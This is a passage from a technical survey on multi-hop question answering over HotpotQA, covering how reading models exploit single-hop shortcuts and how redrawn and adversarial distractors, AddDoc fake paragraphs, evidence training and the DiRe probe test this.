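The new distractors often outscore the gold paragraphs, even though they come from lower in the same ranking. This may be because of what BERT learned from the original distractors, which were included because they share rare words with the question. The paragraph that answers a bridge question often lacks those words, as the bonobo paragraph does, so BERT could have learned to give low scores to paragraphs that contain them. Paragraphs from further down the ranking contain fewer of these words, so they would look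 more like the paragraph with the answer. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it.

DecompRC is partly protected against the antelope paragraph. Its first sub-question asks which animal's habitat the reserve protects, and the answer is the bonobo. The second asks for the bonobo's former name, and the antelope paragraph should not get a high score because it does not mention bonobos. A new distractor can still do harm by supplying a wrong answer to the first sub-question, but it would have to outscore a paragraph that mentions Lomako by name.

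The code that Min, Zhong and colleagues released suggests why the full DecompRC lost 11.50 points. When DecompRC leaves a question whole, the question goes to BERT trained on HotpotQA, the same model that lost 22.40 points. That model's answer about the antelope becomes one of the candidates, and the scorer may select it. The researchers also trained the scorer on data with the original distractors, so it may have learned cues that no longer worked. Without the scorer, DecompRC was 8.84 points behind the full system on the original distractors but only 0.77 points behind on the new ones.

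### Newer models on the new distractors

The BERT model that lost 22 points cannot combine paragraphs. A model that reads all ten together might find the same answers by combining facts, so it might not lose as much. *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (Perez, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) compared several newer systems on the same new distractors, including two that relate paragraphs to each other.

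Their basic reader still takes one paragraph at a time. It uses RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, in a size with about three times as many parameters as the BERT model in the 2019 experiment. It ranks every possible answer $s$ in every paragraph $p$ by the probability

$$P(s) \propto e^{\,l(s) - n(p)}$$

where $l(s)$ rates the answer and $n(p)$ rates how likely the paragraph is to contain none. New distractors add competitors but do not change $l(s) - n(p)$ for an answer in a gold paragraph, so outbidding works as before.

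| System | F1, original distractors | F1, new distractors | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on single-hop questions only | 66.7 | 66.5 | 0.2 |
| RoBERTa, trained on all of HotpotQA | 77.0 | 67.1 | 9.9 |
| RoBERTa with answers to DecompRC's sub-questions | 79.8 | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa with answers to ONUS's sub-questions | 80.1 | 77.1 | 3.0 |
| SAE | 80.2 | 62.6 | 17.6 |
| HGN | 82.2 | 76.1 (approximate) | 6.1 |

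RoBERTa trained on HotpotQA lost 9.9 points, less than half of BERT's loss, even though it has the same limitation. The size of the drop evidently depends on how well a model reads a single paragraph as well as whether it can combine two. RoBERTa was also trained on extra questions from a later version of SQuAD, some of which have no answer in their text. These may have helped it reject irrelevant paragraphs.

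However, the benefit of multi-hop training disappeared almost as completely as it had with BERT. RoBERTa trained on all of HotpotQA outscored the version trained only on single-hop questions by 10.3 points on the original distractors, but by only 0.6 points on the new ones. Better pretraining, the general training on text before any training on questions, prevented the reversal but not the loss of this benefit.

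The next two rows of the table show results when the model gets facts from elsewhere. ONUS, Perez and colleagues' method for splitting questions, needs no hand-labeled examples. A single-hop model answers each sub-question, and they attach the sentence containing the answer to the original question. RoBERTa could then already have the sentence saying that the Lomako reserve protects bonobos when it reads the bonobo paragraph. With ONUS, the added sentences raised F1 by 3.1 points on the original distractors and by 10.0 on the new ones. One would expect a larger gain on the new distractors if the original ones often let a model answer without the first fact.

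Part of the gain may come from RoBERTa receiving a reliable second prediction of the answer, which it could use without combining any information. The attached sentences come from the single-hop models, which lost only 0.2 points when the distractors were replaced, and a sentence can contain the final answer itself. Perez and colleagues found larger gains on questions where an attached sentence contained the final answer. They also found, on the original distractors, that sub-questions without answers did not help, so the benefit comes from the information in the sentences.

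SAE and HGN can both relate paragraphs to each other. SAE selects the paragraphs it predicts are relevant and reads them together, while HGN connects paragraphs, sentences and entities in a network. They scored similarly with the original distractors, but when the distractors were replaced, SAE lost 17.6 points and HGN lost about 6. (HGN's new score is approximate because the copies of Wikipedia did not match.) The ability to combine paragraphs therefore does not by itself protect a system from a large drop in score.

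SAE's drop in F1 is also harder to interpret than BERT's, because two different failures could produce the same drop. SAE may have skipped the first hop, as a single-paragraph reader must, or its selection step may have sent the reading step a new distractor in place of a gold paragraph, so that the reading step never had both facts.

### Choosing distractors that mislead the model

Adversarial selection deliberately picks distractors that mislead single-paragraph BERT, whereas a search for paragraphs similar to the question finds them only by accident. For each question, Min, Wallace and colleagues used TF-IDF to retrieve the 50 best-matching first paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and ran single-paragraph BERT on each. They used the eight paragraphs with the lowest $y_{\text{empty}}$ as distractors, because these are the ones BERT most readily mistakes for the paragraph with the answer.

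BERT's score fell from 67.08 to 46.84 F1, a loss of 20.24 points or 30%. To block shortcuts based on the type of the answer, the researchers ran a second test in which they first restricted the 50 candidates to paragraphs about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, such as people. The score fell to 40.73, 39% below the original.

Only 9.82% of the adversarial distractors were also among the original ones. If all eight originals were among the 50 candidates, choosing eight at random would give an average overlap of 16%. So BERT seems to have mistaken the original distractors for the answer paragraph less often than other paragraphs from the same search. This is some evidence that training had taught it to recognise and reject the originals, but it is not conclusive, because the new search may have missed some of them.

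### A puzzle in the numbers

BERT's F1 fell to 44.68 with the plain redraw and to 46.84 with adversarial selection. Distractors chosen to mislead BERT thus lowered its score slightly less than distractors chosen without using the model.

If both sets came from the same 50 candidates, this should not happen. BERT goes wrong when the lowest-scoring distractor outbids the gold paragraph, and adversarial selection always includes the lowest-scoring candidate of all. Write $P$ for the pool of candidates, $A$ for the eight adversarial distractors and $R$ for any other eight from the pool. Then

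$$\min_{p \in A} y_{\text{empty}}(p) = \min_{p \in P} y_{\text{empty}}(p) \le \min_{p \in R} y_{\text{empty}}(p)$$

Whenever a distractor in $R$ scores higher than the gold paragraph, one in $A$ does too. The adversarial set should therefore produce at least as many errors as $R$.

The result with matched types has the same problem. Restricting the 50 candidates by type only removes paragraphs, so it cannot make the lowest score any lower. BERT should have done at least as well as it did on the unrestricted adversarial set, but it scored 6 points lower.

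Random variation is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Both papers report 67.08 F1 for the original distractors and 38.40 for the open-domain setting, so they probably used the same trained model, and a fixed model gives the same answers on the same input. Even separate training runs should not differ by this much, since Perez and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.5 points on the redrawn set over five runs of RoBERTa.

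The two experiments must then differ in their paragraphs or in how they count answers, and there are several candidates:

- **The pool.** Min, Zhong and colleagues state neither how many paragraphs they retrieved nor which copy of Wikipedia they searched. Their new distractors may have come from outside the 50 that Min, Wallace and colleagues used.
- **The filter.** Min, Zhong and colleagues excluded paragraphs that changed the correct answer. Min, Wallace and colleagues mention no such rule.
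- **The text.** Paragraphs from another copy of Wikipedia, or prepared by another program, could differ from the training data in wording or punctuation. Neither group describes this step for the new distractors.

The scores may depend on whether the filter removes distractors that contain the right answer. One question asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught. If a distractor describes another university in the same city, BERT would take the city from the wrong paragraph and get full credit. Adversarial selection favours paragraphs that seem to contain the answer, and some of them actually do, which would raise the adversarial score. Matching by type might then lower the score by removing some of these paragraphs. All three scores would make sense if the filter in the plain redraw excluded every paragraph containing the right answer.

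That remains a guess. The appendices of the two papers neither confirm it nor rule it out, and the guide to DecompRC's code lists no script or data file for the new distractors. Someone could check by counting how many distractors in each set contain the correct answer. Until then, the 2-point difference is no reason to think that an ordinary search finds harder distractors than adversarial selection. In both experiments, though, BERT loses at least 20 points when other retrieved paragraphs replace the original distractors.

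### Training on adversarial distractors

A model may do badly on new distractors simply because they are unfamiliar. To test this, Min, Wallace and colleagues also selected adversarial distractors for the training questions, retrained the model on them, and measured how much of the lost score it recovered.

| Distractors in the test | F1 after training on original distractors | F1 after training on adversarial distractors |
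|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Adversarial | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Adversarial, matched by type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

Retraining recovered about two thirds of the lost score, both on the adversarial distractors and on those matched by type. The retrained model still reads each paragraph separately, so it cannot do two-hop reasoning. Its recovery therefore shows that many questions remained answerable from one paragraph.

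By the researchers' hand count, 34% of bridge questions would be answerable in a single hop even with ideal distractors. A model that answered only those bridge questions correctly, and kept its 58 F1 on comparison questions, would score roughly 39 F1 on the whole development set. Guessing between plausible answers would raise that score somewhat, but the retrained model scored 60.10 F1.

One possibility is that the model learned a new shortcut. The adversarial distractors are all paragraphs that the old model mistook for the right one, so they may share features that a new model can learn to reject. The model would then have replaced cues that worked on the original distractors with cues that work on the adversarial ones, which fits the drop from 67.08 to 59.12 on the original distractors.

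Alternatively, the retrained model may have learned to read single paragraphs more carefully. When the question is about the industrialist who founded Kaiser Ventures and the distractors are weak, a model can answer it by looking for any industrialist. With several industrialists among the ten paragraphs, it has to find the one who founded that company. This is a real skill, though it involves only one hop. The retrained model's scores support this view to some extent, because they are nearly the same on all three kinds of distractor, while the old model's range from 41 to 67. A model that depended on the peculiarities of one set should do noticeably worse on the others.

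The drop on the original distractors is consistent with both views, because a model that had switched from a shortcut to careful reading would also lose points where the shortcut used to work.

The test is also limited because its adversarial distractors were the ones that misled the old model. The retrained model makes different mistakes, so these are no longer the hardest eight of the 50 for it. Finding out what it had learned would require selecting distractors again with the retrained model. If its score then fell back to the forties, it had probably learned to recognise the first adversarial set, while a score that stayed near 60 would suggest better reading. Min, Wallace and colleagues do not report such a second round.

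They conclude that their distractors were still too weak to make both hops necessary, and they suspect TF-IDF retrieval is the cause. Adversarial selection can only choose from the paragraphs TF-IDF retrieves. If the 50 candidates for the Lomako question are nearly all about reserves, parks and islands, they are unlikely to include a second animal with a former name, and matching by type cannot add one.

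Adding more distractors does not seem to solve the problem. Single-paragraph BERT, which cannot combine two facts, still reached 53.12 F1 when the researchers gave it the gold paragraphs and 500 retrieved ones. This score is not directly comparable with the 46.84 for eight adversarial distractors, because the researchers also trained a version of the model further on retrieved paragraphs for the open-domain tests, and they do not specify which version produced the 53.12. To make the first hop necessary for the Lomako question, an experimenter has to find or write paragraphs that resemble the one on the bonobo.

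## Writing a distractor that defeats a known shortcut

A search can return only paragraphs that already exist, but researchers who know which shortcut they want to block can write the missing distractor themselves. Jia and Liang (2017) were the first to do this for reading comprehension. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, they added single sentences to SQuAD passages. One question asks which city Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880, and the passage gives Prague. Their program changed the details of the question, filled in a wrong city and added the sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" to the passage. Prague is still correct because the new sentence is about someone else. When the program chose the most damaging of up to five such sentences, the average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When it chose one sentence at random, the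 average fell to about 47, while people's scores fell by only 3.4 points.

Jiang and Bansal applied the idea to HotpotQA, using whole paragraphs. They read 50 bridge questions from the development set and found that a reader could skip the first hop in 26 of them. In such questions, the retrieved distractors may partly match the question without offering a plausible wrong answer. *Interpretability and Robustness for Multi-Hop QA*, a workshop talk by Bansal (2019), shows two such distractors for the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father. One is about Pelé, whom the IFFHS voted World Player of the Century, but in the wrong year, 1999. The other is about a handball goalkeeper who won a vote in 2009 and has no connection to the IFFHS.

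### How AddDoc makes a fake paragraph

Jiang and Bansal illustrate their procedure, AddDoc, with a question about the headquarters of the company where the Indian singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. One gold paragraph names the company, Tata Consultancy Services, and the other gives the location of its headquarters, Mumbai. None of the original distractors contains the word "headquarter", so a model can find Mumbai by looking for that word.

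AddDoc copies the gold paragraph that contains the answer and replaces the answer, "Mumbai", with "Delhi". It finds the substitute using GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. The substitute must be among the ten words nearest to the answer and share no more than three consecutive letters with it. If no word qualifies, AddDoc uses the answer to another question, drawn at random. In multi-word answers, it changes only one word, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender".

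The copy now makes a false statement about Tata Consultancy Services, and a reader who followed both hops would find two answers. AddDoc therefore replaces the copy's title, wherever it occurs, with the title of a random article, here Valencia Street Circuit, a motor-racing track. If the copy also mentions the title of the other gold paragraph, AddDoc replaces that too. Nothing then connects the copy to Warrier's employer, and Mumbai is again the only correct answer.

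| | Gold paragraph | Fake paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Tata Consultancy Services | Valencia Street Circuit |
| Business | IT services and consulting | IT services and consulting |
| Headquarters | Mumbai, Maharashtra | Delhi, Maharashtra |
| Parent company | Tata Group | Valencia Group |

The title "Tata Consultancy Services" appears in both gold paragraphs, but a random title borrowed for a fake paragraph would appear only in the fake. A model trained on such examples could learn to ignore any paragraph whose title occurs nowhere else, so for every fake, AddDoc adds a real paragraph that contains the borrowed title. Jiang and Bansal found that models trained without these added paragraphs did equally well on a test that included them, so the models had not learned to use this cue. Jiang and Bansal kept the step in case later models learned to use it.

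Each added paragraph replaces an original distractor. The main test uses four fakes, which together with their four companions fill all eight distractor places. Jiang and Bansal also ran a test with eight fakes. These and their eight companions would not fit into ten paragraphs, and Jiang and Bansal do not explain how they handled this.

Unlike adversarial selection, AddDoc does not consult a model, so every model can face the same fakes. It leaves comparison questions unchanged.

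The fake paragraphs make strange claims, such as that Delhi is in Maharashtra or that a racing track sells IT services. Ho and colleagues list AddDoc among the methods whose examples could not occur in the real world. This strangeness makes the fakes easier for a careful reader to dismiss, so it does not excuse a model's errors on them. But a model trained on fakes could learn to recognise them by their strangeness.

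### How far the scores fell

The baseline is the model that Yang and colleagues published with HotpotQA. Unlike single-paragraph BERT, it reads all ten paragraphs together, so it could combine two facts. A second version also learns to mark the sentences that the crowd workers had marked as evidence (supporting-fact supervision). Jiang and Bansal also built a model that goes through the question in two steps.

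They report exact match because the fake answers often share words with the right ones and would earn partial credit in F1.

| Model, trained on original distractors | EM, original distractors | EM, four fakes | Fall in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 15.65 | 37% |
| Baseline with supporting-fact supervision | 43.12 | 34.00 | 9.12 | 21% |
| Two-hop model | 47.68 | 34.71 | 12.97 | 27% |
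| Two-hop model with supporting-fact supervision | 46.41 | 32.30 | 14.11 | 30% |

The comparison questions did not change, so the baseline's whole loss comes from the other 79% of the development set, where its score fell by about 20 points.

The way the baseline matches words makes it easy to mislead. It computes a similarity $M_{q,t}$ between every question word $q$ and every word $t$ of the text, and at one stage keeps only the best match for each word of the text:

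$$m_t = \max_q M_{q,t}$$

The higher $m_t$ is, the more attention the word gets. "Headquartered" matches a word in the question, so it gets a high $m_t$ in the Tata paragraph and in all four fake paragraphs, whichever company each one describes.

The two-hop model has a control unit, which gives each question word a weight $c_q$ and changes the weights between steps. The weights add up to 1, and the model uses them to compute an average instead of taking the maximum:

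$$m_t = \sum_q c_q M_{q,t}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a matching pair of words has a similarity of 5 and any other pair has 0. In the first step, the question word "Warrier" has a weight of 0.8 and "headquartered" has 0.2. "Warrier" in the text gets a value of 4 and "headquartered" gets 1, so the model attends mainly to the singer's paragraph. In the second step, the weights are reversed, so the model attends mainly to "headquartered". The baseline would give both words a 5 at the same time.

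These weights alone cannot identify the fake paragraph, because in the second step "headquartered" also gets a 4 in the Valencia paragraph. To reject that paragraph, the model has to use the company it identified in the first step. Jiang and Bansal therefore also trained it to predict the bridge entity after the first step.

They conclude that the two-hop model is more robust than the baseline. Its score with fakes is 8 points higher, but it already led by 5 points with the original distractors. Removing the control unit lowered its score with fakes by 2.3 points, and removing the bridge-entity training lowered it by 2.9. But both removals also lowered the score on the original distractors, and the version without bridge-entity training lost only 11.5 points to the fakes, less than the full model. These parts seem to have improved the model in general more than they protected it from fakes.

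A later model passes the bridge entity on more directly. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning*, built it from modules that each do one kind of step. For a bridge question, a module called Find first distributes attention weights $a_t$ over the words of the text. Ideally, most of the weight lands on "Tata Consultancy Services". A module called Relocate then computes

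$$b = \sum_t a_t h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the list of numbers that represents word $t$. Before it searches for the headquarters, it multiplies the list for every word in the text by $b$, position by position. Words connected with Tata Consultancy Services should then stand out, and those about a Valencia company should not. According to scores that Bansal presented, this network fell from 50.13 to 44.70, a loss of 5.4 points. That is the smallest loss of any of these models before training on fakes, although the network differs from the baseline in other ways too.

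Bansal also tested a BERT model that only selects paragraphs. It picked exactly the two gold paragraphs for 89.44% of questions with the original distractors and for 44.67% with AddDoc's fakes. SAE may have lost points on the redrawn distractors because it made the same kind of selection error, though the fakes are harder to rule out than ordinary paragraphs.

### Where the wrong answers came from

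A lower score does not by itself show that a model was using the shortcut, because some fake paragraphs might support a second correct answer. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 examples and found no fake paragraph that contradicted the true answer. With a sample that small, the true rate of contradictions could still be up to about 6%, but that would explain at most 6 of the 15.65 points the baseline lost.

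Jiang and Bansal looked at the questions that the baseline had answered correctly with the original distractors but got wrong with the fakes. In 96.3% of them, the new answer included text from a fake. (Their reference to the results suggests that this was the version with supporting-fact supervision.) If the strange text had only confused the model in some general way, its new errors should have been scattered over the ten paragraphs. Spread evenly over the nine paragraphs other than the one with the answer, only about 44% of the errors would have included text from one of the four fakes.

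Jia and Liang found nearly the same proportion on SQuAD. When a model missed a question it had answered correctly before the distracting sentence was added, its answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time. For people, the figure was only 27.3%, and most of their errors were ordinary slips unrelated to the sentence.

Where the wrong answers come from is stronger evidence about the mechanism than the drop in score, because the fake paragraph differs from the gold paragraph in a known way. The Valencia paragraph has the wording that surrounds the answer but describes the wrong company. A model that answers "Delhi" has matched that wording and skipped the first hop, which is meant to check the company. The shortcut explanation predicts this particular error, whereas general confusion would produce many different ones.

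The 96.3% is probably a little too high as a measure of this. The models predict the start and end of an answer separately, so some predicted answers ran across several paragraphs. Such an answer can easily include part of a fake paragraph even if the model didn't select that paragraph. A model that attempted both hops but confused the two companies would also answer from a fake paragraph.

The baseline also did not rely on word matching alone. If it could not tell the gold paragraph from four near-copies, it would have picked the gold paragraph about one time in five. Assuming it was equally accurate on bridge and comparison questions before the change, its score on bridge questions would then have dropped from 42 to about 8, but it dropped only to about 22. The model may sometimes have used the first gold paragraph and sometimes preferred the paragraph whose title suited its content.

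Some questions also remain single-hop no matter which distractors are added, like the earlier one about Kaiser Ventures. Jiang and Bansal give the example of a question about who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. The paragraph on *The Babadook* identifies it as her debut and names the producers, so a fake paragraph that credited her with a different debut would contradict the right answer.

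Jiang and Bansal recommend that future datasets keep the last part of a question vague to make word matching harder. For example, "what government position" gives a model fewer words to match than "voted to be by the IFFHS in 1992." Vague wording does less to stop a model from guessing by the type of the answer, which works on the Corliss Archer question. AddDoc's fake paragraphs can defeat both shortcuts, because a copied paragraph usually keeps the wording and also contains an answer of the same type.

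### Training on the fakes

Jiang and Bansal then made fake paragraphs for the training questions and added 40% of these altered examples to the normal training data. The table gives exact match scores after this training.

| Model, trained with fakes | Original distractors | Four fakes | Eight fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.55 | 37.65 | 34.14 |
| Baseline with supporting-fact supervision | 45.12 | 44.65 | 43.42 |
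| Two-hop model | 45.71 | 40.72 | 37.26 |
| Two-hop model with supporting-fact supervision | 47.08 | 46.87 | 44.28 |

After training on fakes, the baseline regained 70% of what it had lost to the four fakes. Both models with supporting-fact supervision regained all they had lost and scored almost the same with fakes as without. On the test with four fakes, adding this supervision to the baseline raised its score by 7 points, while using the two-hop design without supervision raised it by 3. The supervision probably helped more because a model has to find the sentence about Warrier's job to mark the evidence, and that sentence names the company. Before training on fakes, the supervision had helped the baseline but not the two-hop model.

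It is less clear whether the models had learned to take both hops. Jia and Liang had also retrained a model on their added sentences, which raised its F1 on passages with such sentences from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different wrong answers, the retrained model's F1 was 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the wrong answers used in training.

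Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, responded by varying both the position of the added sentence and the wrong answers. AddDoc's training data likewise places fakes at random positions. When Jiang and Bansal put all the fakes at the start of the text instead, no model's score changed by more than about 0.3 points. Doubling the number of fakes lowered scores by 1.2 to 3.5 points. Jiang and Bansal conclude that the improvement comes from multi-hop reasoning and not from new shortcuts in the fakes.

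But AddDoc produced the fakes in all of these tests. The gold paragraph is the only one of five near-copies whose title and text belong together, and a model could learn to choose it for that reason without reading about Warrier. The companion paragraphs do not remove this cue. We could test for it by training single-paragraph BERT on the same fakes. If its score recovered on questions that need both hops, it would have to be using something within the paragraph.

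In the workshop talk, Bansal raised the possibility that training may have protected the models against only one kind of attack. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found that AddDoc's fake paragraphs did not lower the scores of the large language models Llama 2 and Mixtral, but a model that resists AddDoc can still have other weaknesses.

### Altering one hop of the question

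AddDoc always starts from the paragraph with the answer, but a 2021 method can target any hop. It represents the route from an entity in the question to the answer as a chain and matches each part of the question to a hop. It then changes only the part for the chosen hop and turns the result into a misleading sentence. In the Warrier question, changing the first hop might produce a sentence about the headquarters of another singer's former employer, while changing the second might produce one about where Warrier's employer was founded.

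Such sentences significantly lowered the scores of three HotpotQA models. Comparing their effects at each hop could also show which part of a question a model doesn't use. A model that skips the first hop should be misled by the sentence about the other singer's employer, but not necessarily by the one about where the company was founded.

### Training a model to notice missing evidence

A trainer can penalise a model for being confident when evidence is missing, instead of adding competing answers. *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a question asking which country became independent when World War II ended. The passage says only that Korea became independent in 1945, not when the war ended. A model still answers "Korea" because the question asks for a country.

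Lee and colleagues made training passages that contain the answer but not all the evidence. Some consist only of the sentence with the answer, some combine that sentence with irrelevant paragraphs, and some pair one gold paragraph with a distractor. The model should not be confident on any of these.

It also needs examples in which the evidence is complete. HotpotQA's workers had marked the evidence, but Lee and colleagues wanted a method that works without such labels, so they let the model find the evidence itself. If $D$ is the passage, $Q$ the question and $A$ the right answer, the effect of deleting a sentence $S$ is

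$$\Delta P_S = P(A \mid Q, D) - P(A \mid Q, D \setminus S)$$

A large value means the model's confidence in the answer drops sharply without that sentence. The full method also measures how much the model's confidence rises when the sentence is added to those already selected. On the training data, the method found 87% of the sentences that the workers had marked, but 39% of the sentences it selected were ones they had not marked.

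Simply penalising confidence on incomplete passages might also make the model less confident on complete ones. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second predictor and deliberately trained it to take the shortcut, that is, to give the right answer on incomplete passages. If $\hat{P}$ is its probability distribution over answers and $P$ that of the main predictor, training on these passages minimises

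$$D_{CE}(\hat{P}, A) - \lambda D_{KL}(\hat{P} \parallel P)$$

The first term is small when the shortcut predictor gives the right answer. The second term measures how much the two predictors differ. It is subtracted, so training pushes the main predictor away from the shortcut predictor. The constant $\lambda$, set to 0.01, controls how strong this push is.

For a harder test, they kept only the 1,653 development questions on which a single-paragraph reader had scored zero F1.

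| Model | Text it reads at a time | F1, all questions | F1, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-paragraph reader | One paragraph | 68.65 | 0 |
| Single-paragraph reader | Two paragraphs | 62.01 | 30.07 |
| Model by Lee and colleagues | One paragraph | 32.61 | 19.81 |
| Model by Lee and colleagues | Two paragraphs | 68.08 | 41.69 |
| Model by Lee and colleagues | Selected sentences | 70.21 | 44.57 |

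When given one paragraph at a time, Lee and colleagues' model scored less than half as much as the single-paragraph reader. This low score is a good sign, because it suggests that the model had largely stopped answering from incomplete evidence. The scores on the harder questions are less informative, because the single-paragraph reader's zero results from how Lee and colleagues selected those questions, and almost any other model would do better on them.

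Without any evidence training, their model scored 66.42 on all questions and 40.75 on the harder ones. Evidence training added 3.8 points on both sets, so it was no more helpful on the questions the single-paragraph reader had failed than on the full set. Training on only the incomplete passages gave scores of 68.51 and 40.78, so learning to notice missing evidence barely helped on the harder questions until the model also trained on complete evidence. The harder questions still have their original distractors, so these scores do not show whether the model would reject a fake like the Valencia paragraph.

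## Removing one fact or asking the sub-questions

Many HotpotQA models read several paragraphs together, but a high score does not show that they combine facts from them. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a test that works on any such model. They remove one gold paragraph at a time and measure how much of the score remains. The remaining score could come from disconnected reasoning ("DiRe"), their term for reaching an answer without using either fact to select or interpret the other.

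### The DiRe probe

One example question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One gold paragraph gives 1947 as the year the Cold War started, and the other gives it as the year India became independent. If no other paragraph mentions a country becoming independent, a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War started.

The probe runs the model twice on each question, once without the first gold paragraph $f_1$ and once without the second, $f_2$. The eight distractors stay in place both times. Each run produces an answer, $a_1$ or $a_2$, with a confidence $s$, and the probe keeps the more confident one:

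$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}} s(a)$$

It then compares the F1 of $\hat{a}$ with the F1 of the answer $a$ that the model gives when it has all ten paragraphs, and counts the lower of the two:

$$\text{DiRe} = \min\big(F_1(a),\, F_1(\hat{a})\big)$$

The minimum ensures that a model gets no credit in the probe for a question it misses with the full text. With invented confidences, the Cold War question might go like this:

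| Paragraphs the model reads | Answer | Confidence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | India | 0.9 | 1 |
| All but the one on the Cold War | India | 0.8 | 1 |
| All but the one on India | 1950 | 0.3 | 0 |

The more confident of the last two answers is "India", so the DiRe score is min(1, 1) = 1. The model got full credit without having both facts in either run. If it had answered "1950" with a confidence of 0.85, the DiRe score would have been 0, and the point would have counted as needing both facts.

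A single-paragraph reader should lose nothing in this test. Every paragraph is present in at least one of the two runs, so if $C$ is the set of ten paragraphs, the lowest $y_{\text{empty}}$ in the two runs together is also the lowest of all ten:

$$\min\Big(\min_{p \in C \setminus \{f_1\}} y_{\text{empty}}(p),\ \min_{p \in C \setminus \{f_2\}} y_{\text{empty}}(p)\Big) = \min_{p \in C} y_{\text{empty}}(p)$$

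Trivedi and colleagues checked this with a single-paragraph version of XLNet, a language model that can normally read all ten paragraphs at once. Its two scores were nearly identical.

The normal XLNet reached 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. It could still get 54.4 of those points with one fact missing, so only 17.5 needed both facts. The researchers' rebuilt version of the 2018 baseline reached 60.2 F1, and about the same number of its points needed both facts. Nearly all of XLNet's 12-point lead therefore came from questions that it could also answer with one fact missing. The result hardly changed when the researchers first trained the models on 1% or 5% of the probe's examples, so unfamiliar input does not seem to explain it.

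HotpotQA also scores models on finding the evidence, which the probe can test by combining the paragraphs a model selects in the two runs. An XLNet model trained for the probe scored 91.2 F1 on identifying the gold paragraphs and 75.7 F1 on the supporting sentences, although it never had both gold paragraphs at once. A model can therefore select the right evidence without connecting it.

Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, repeated the probe with four models.

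| Model | F1, full text | F1, DiRe probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 | 47.5 | 26.7 |
| XLNet | 76.2 | 50.3 | 25.9 |
| DFGN | 71.7 | 44.5 | 27.2 |
| HGN | 73.3 | 47.0 | 26.3 |

Their XLNet lost more than the 17.5 points that Trivedi and colleagues found, so the exact figure depends on details of training or scoring. But the four models hardly differ from each other, even though HGN was designed to connect paragraphs. (Models can differ in the probe. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) found less disconnected reasoning in its own graph-based model than in the earlier system it compared it with.)

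### Removing a fact and adding a rival

A high DiRe score does not prove that a model skipped a hop when it had the full text. The probe forces the model to answer even when evidence is missing, and a model that normally uses both facts might then guess "India" too.

The graduate students whom Min, Wallace and colleagues recruited show how much this matters. They lost only about 5 of their 87 F1 points without the first-hop paragraph, so by the probe's logic fewer of their points than of XLNet's needed both facts. Nobody would conclude that graduate students are worse than XLNet at connecting two facts. (The comparison is rough, since different students did the two versions and the probe takes its minimum question by question.)

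Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge from outside the text causes a similar problem. A model that learned in training that the Cold War started in 1947 can complete both hops without the paragraph that gives the date, and the probe would wrongly count this as disconnected reasoning.

This problem is severe for current language models. Tao and colleagues removed one piece of gold evidence at a time and counted how often a model failed a question it had answered correctly with the full text. On HotpotQA, the three models they tested failed only 16.6% of these questions on average. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text did not change their accuracy.

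Suppose each question has two such pieces of evidence, one of which states the answer. Even if removing that piece caused all the losses, the models would have lost only 33% of their correct answers when it was missing. At least two thirds of the time, they would still have given the answer without the text that states it. Weak distractors cannot explain this unless they contain the answer. Memory most likely explains much of it, though guesses on yes/no questions must also have helped.

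A distractor swap leaves both facts in the text, so the model can answer without guessing. Removing a fact tests whether the model needed it, while a swap tests whether the model will take its answer from a competing paragraph. The table compares the two for some of the earlier questions. The third column is for removing the gold paragraph that does not contain the answer, and the last is for adding a paragraph that fits only the last hop, such as one on another animal with a former name.

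| Question | What the reader does with the full text | After the removal | After adding a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former name of the animal in the Lomako reserve | Skips the first hop | Still right | May choose the rival |
| Former name of the animal in the Lomako reserve | Takes both hops | Probably still right, by guessing | Still right |
| Founder of Kaiser Ventures | Reads one paragraph carefully | Still right | Still right |
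| City of the university where Hefferline taught | Takes both hops | Has to guess between several universities | Still right |

Both tests indicate that single-paragraph BERT does not connect facts and that many HotpotQA answers do not depend on the first hop. Their results differ for the second row, where removing a fact makes a two-hop reader look like one that skips a hop. They also differ for a reader that takes both hops but gets confused by additional similar text. Swapping the distractors might lower that reader's score for reasons unrelated to a shortcut, whereas removing a fact adds no confusing text.

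This may be why models' losses vary much less when a fact is removed than when paragraphs are swapped. Each of Guo and colleagues' four models lost 26 or 27 points after removal. In Perez and colleagues' swap, losses ranged from 0.2 to 17.6 points, and HGN lost only about 6. The two sets of models differ, but the pattern suggests that removal mostly measures how many questions a model can answer with part of the evidence. The results of a swap depend more on how each model chooses between candidates.

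### Training on insufficient context

A model has less reason to guess if it can report that evidence is missing. Trivedi and colleagues therefore turned each question into a group of three versions. Two of them lack one gold paragraph each, and the model should label these as insufficient. The third has both gold paragraphs but lacks one distractor, so all three have nine paragraphs and their length gives nothing away. Here the model should report that the evidence is sufficient and answer the question. It gets credit for the answer only if all three labels are right:

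$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} F_1 & \text{if all three labels are right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

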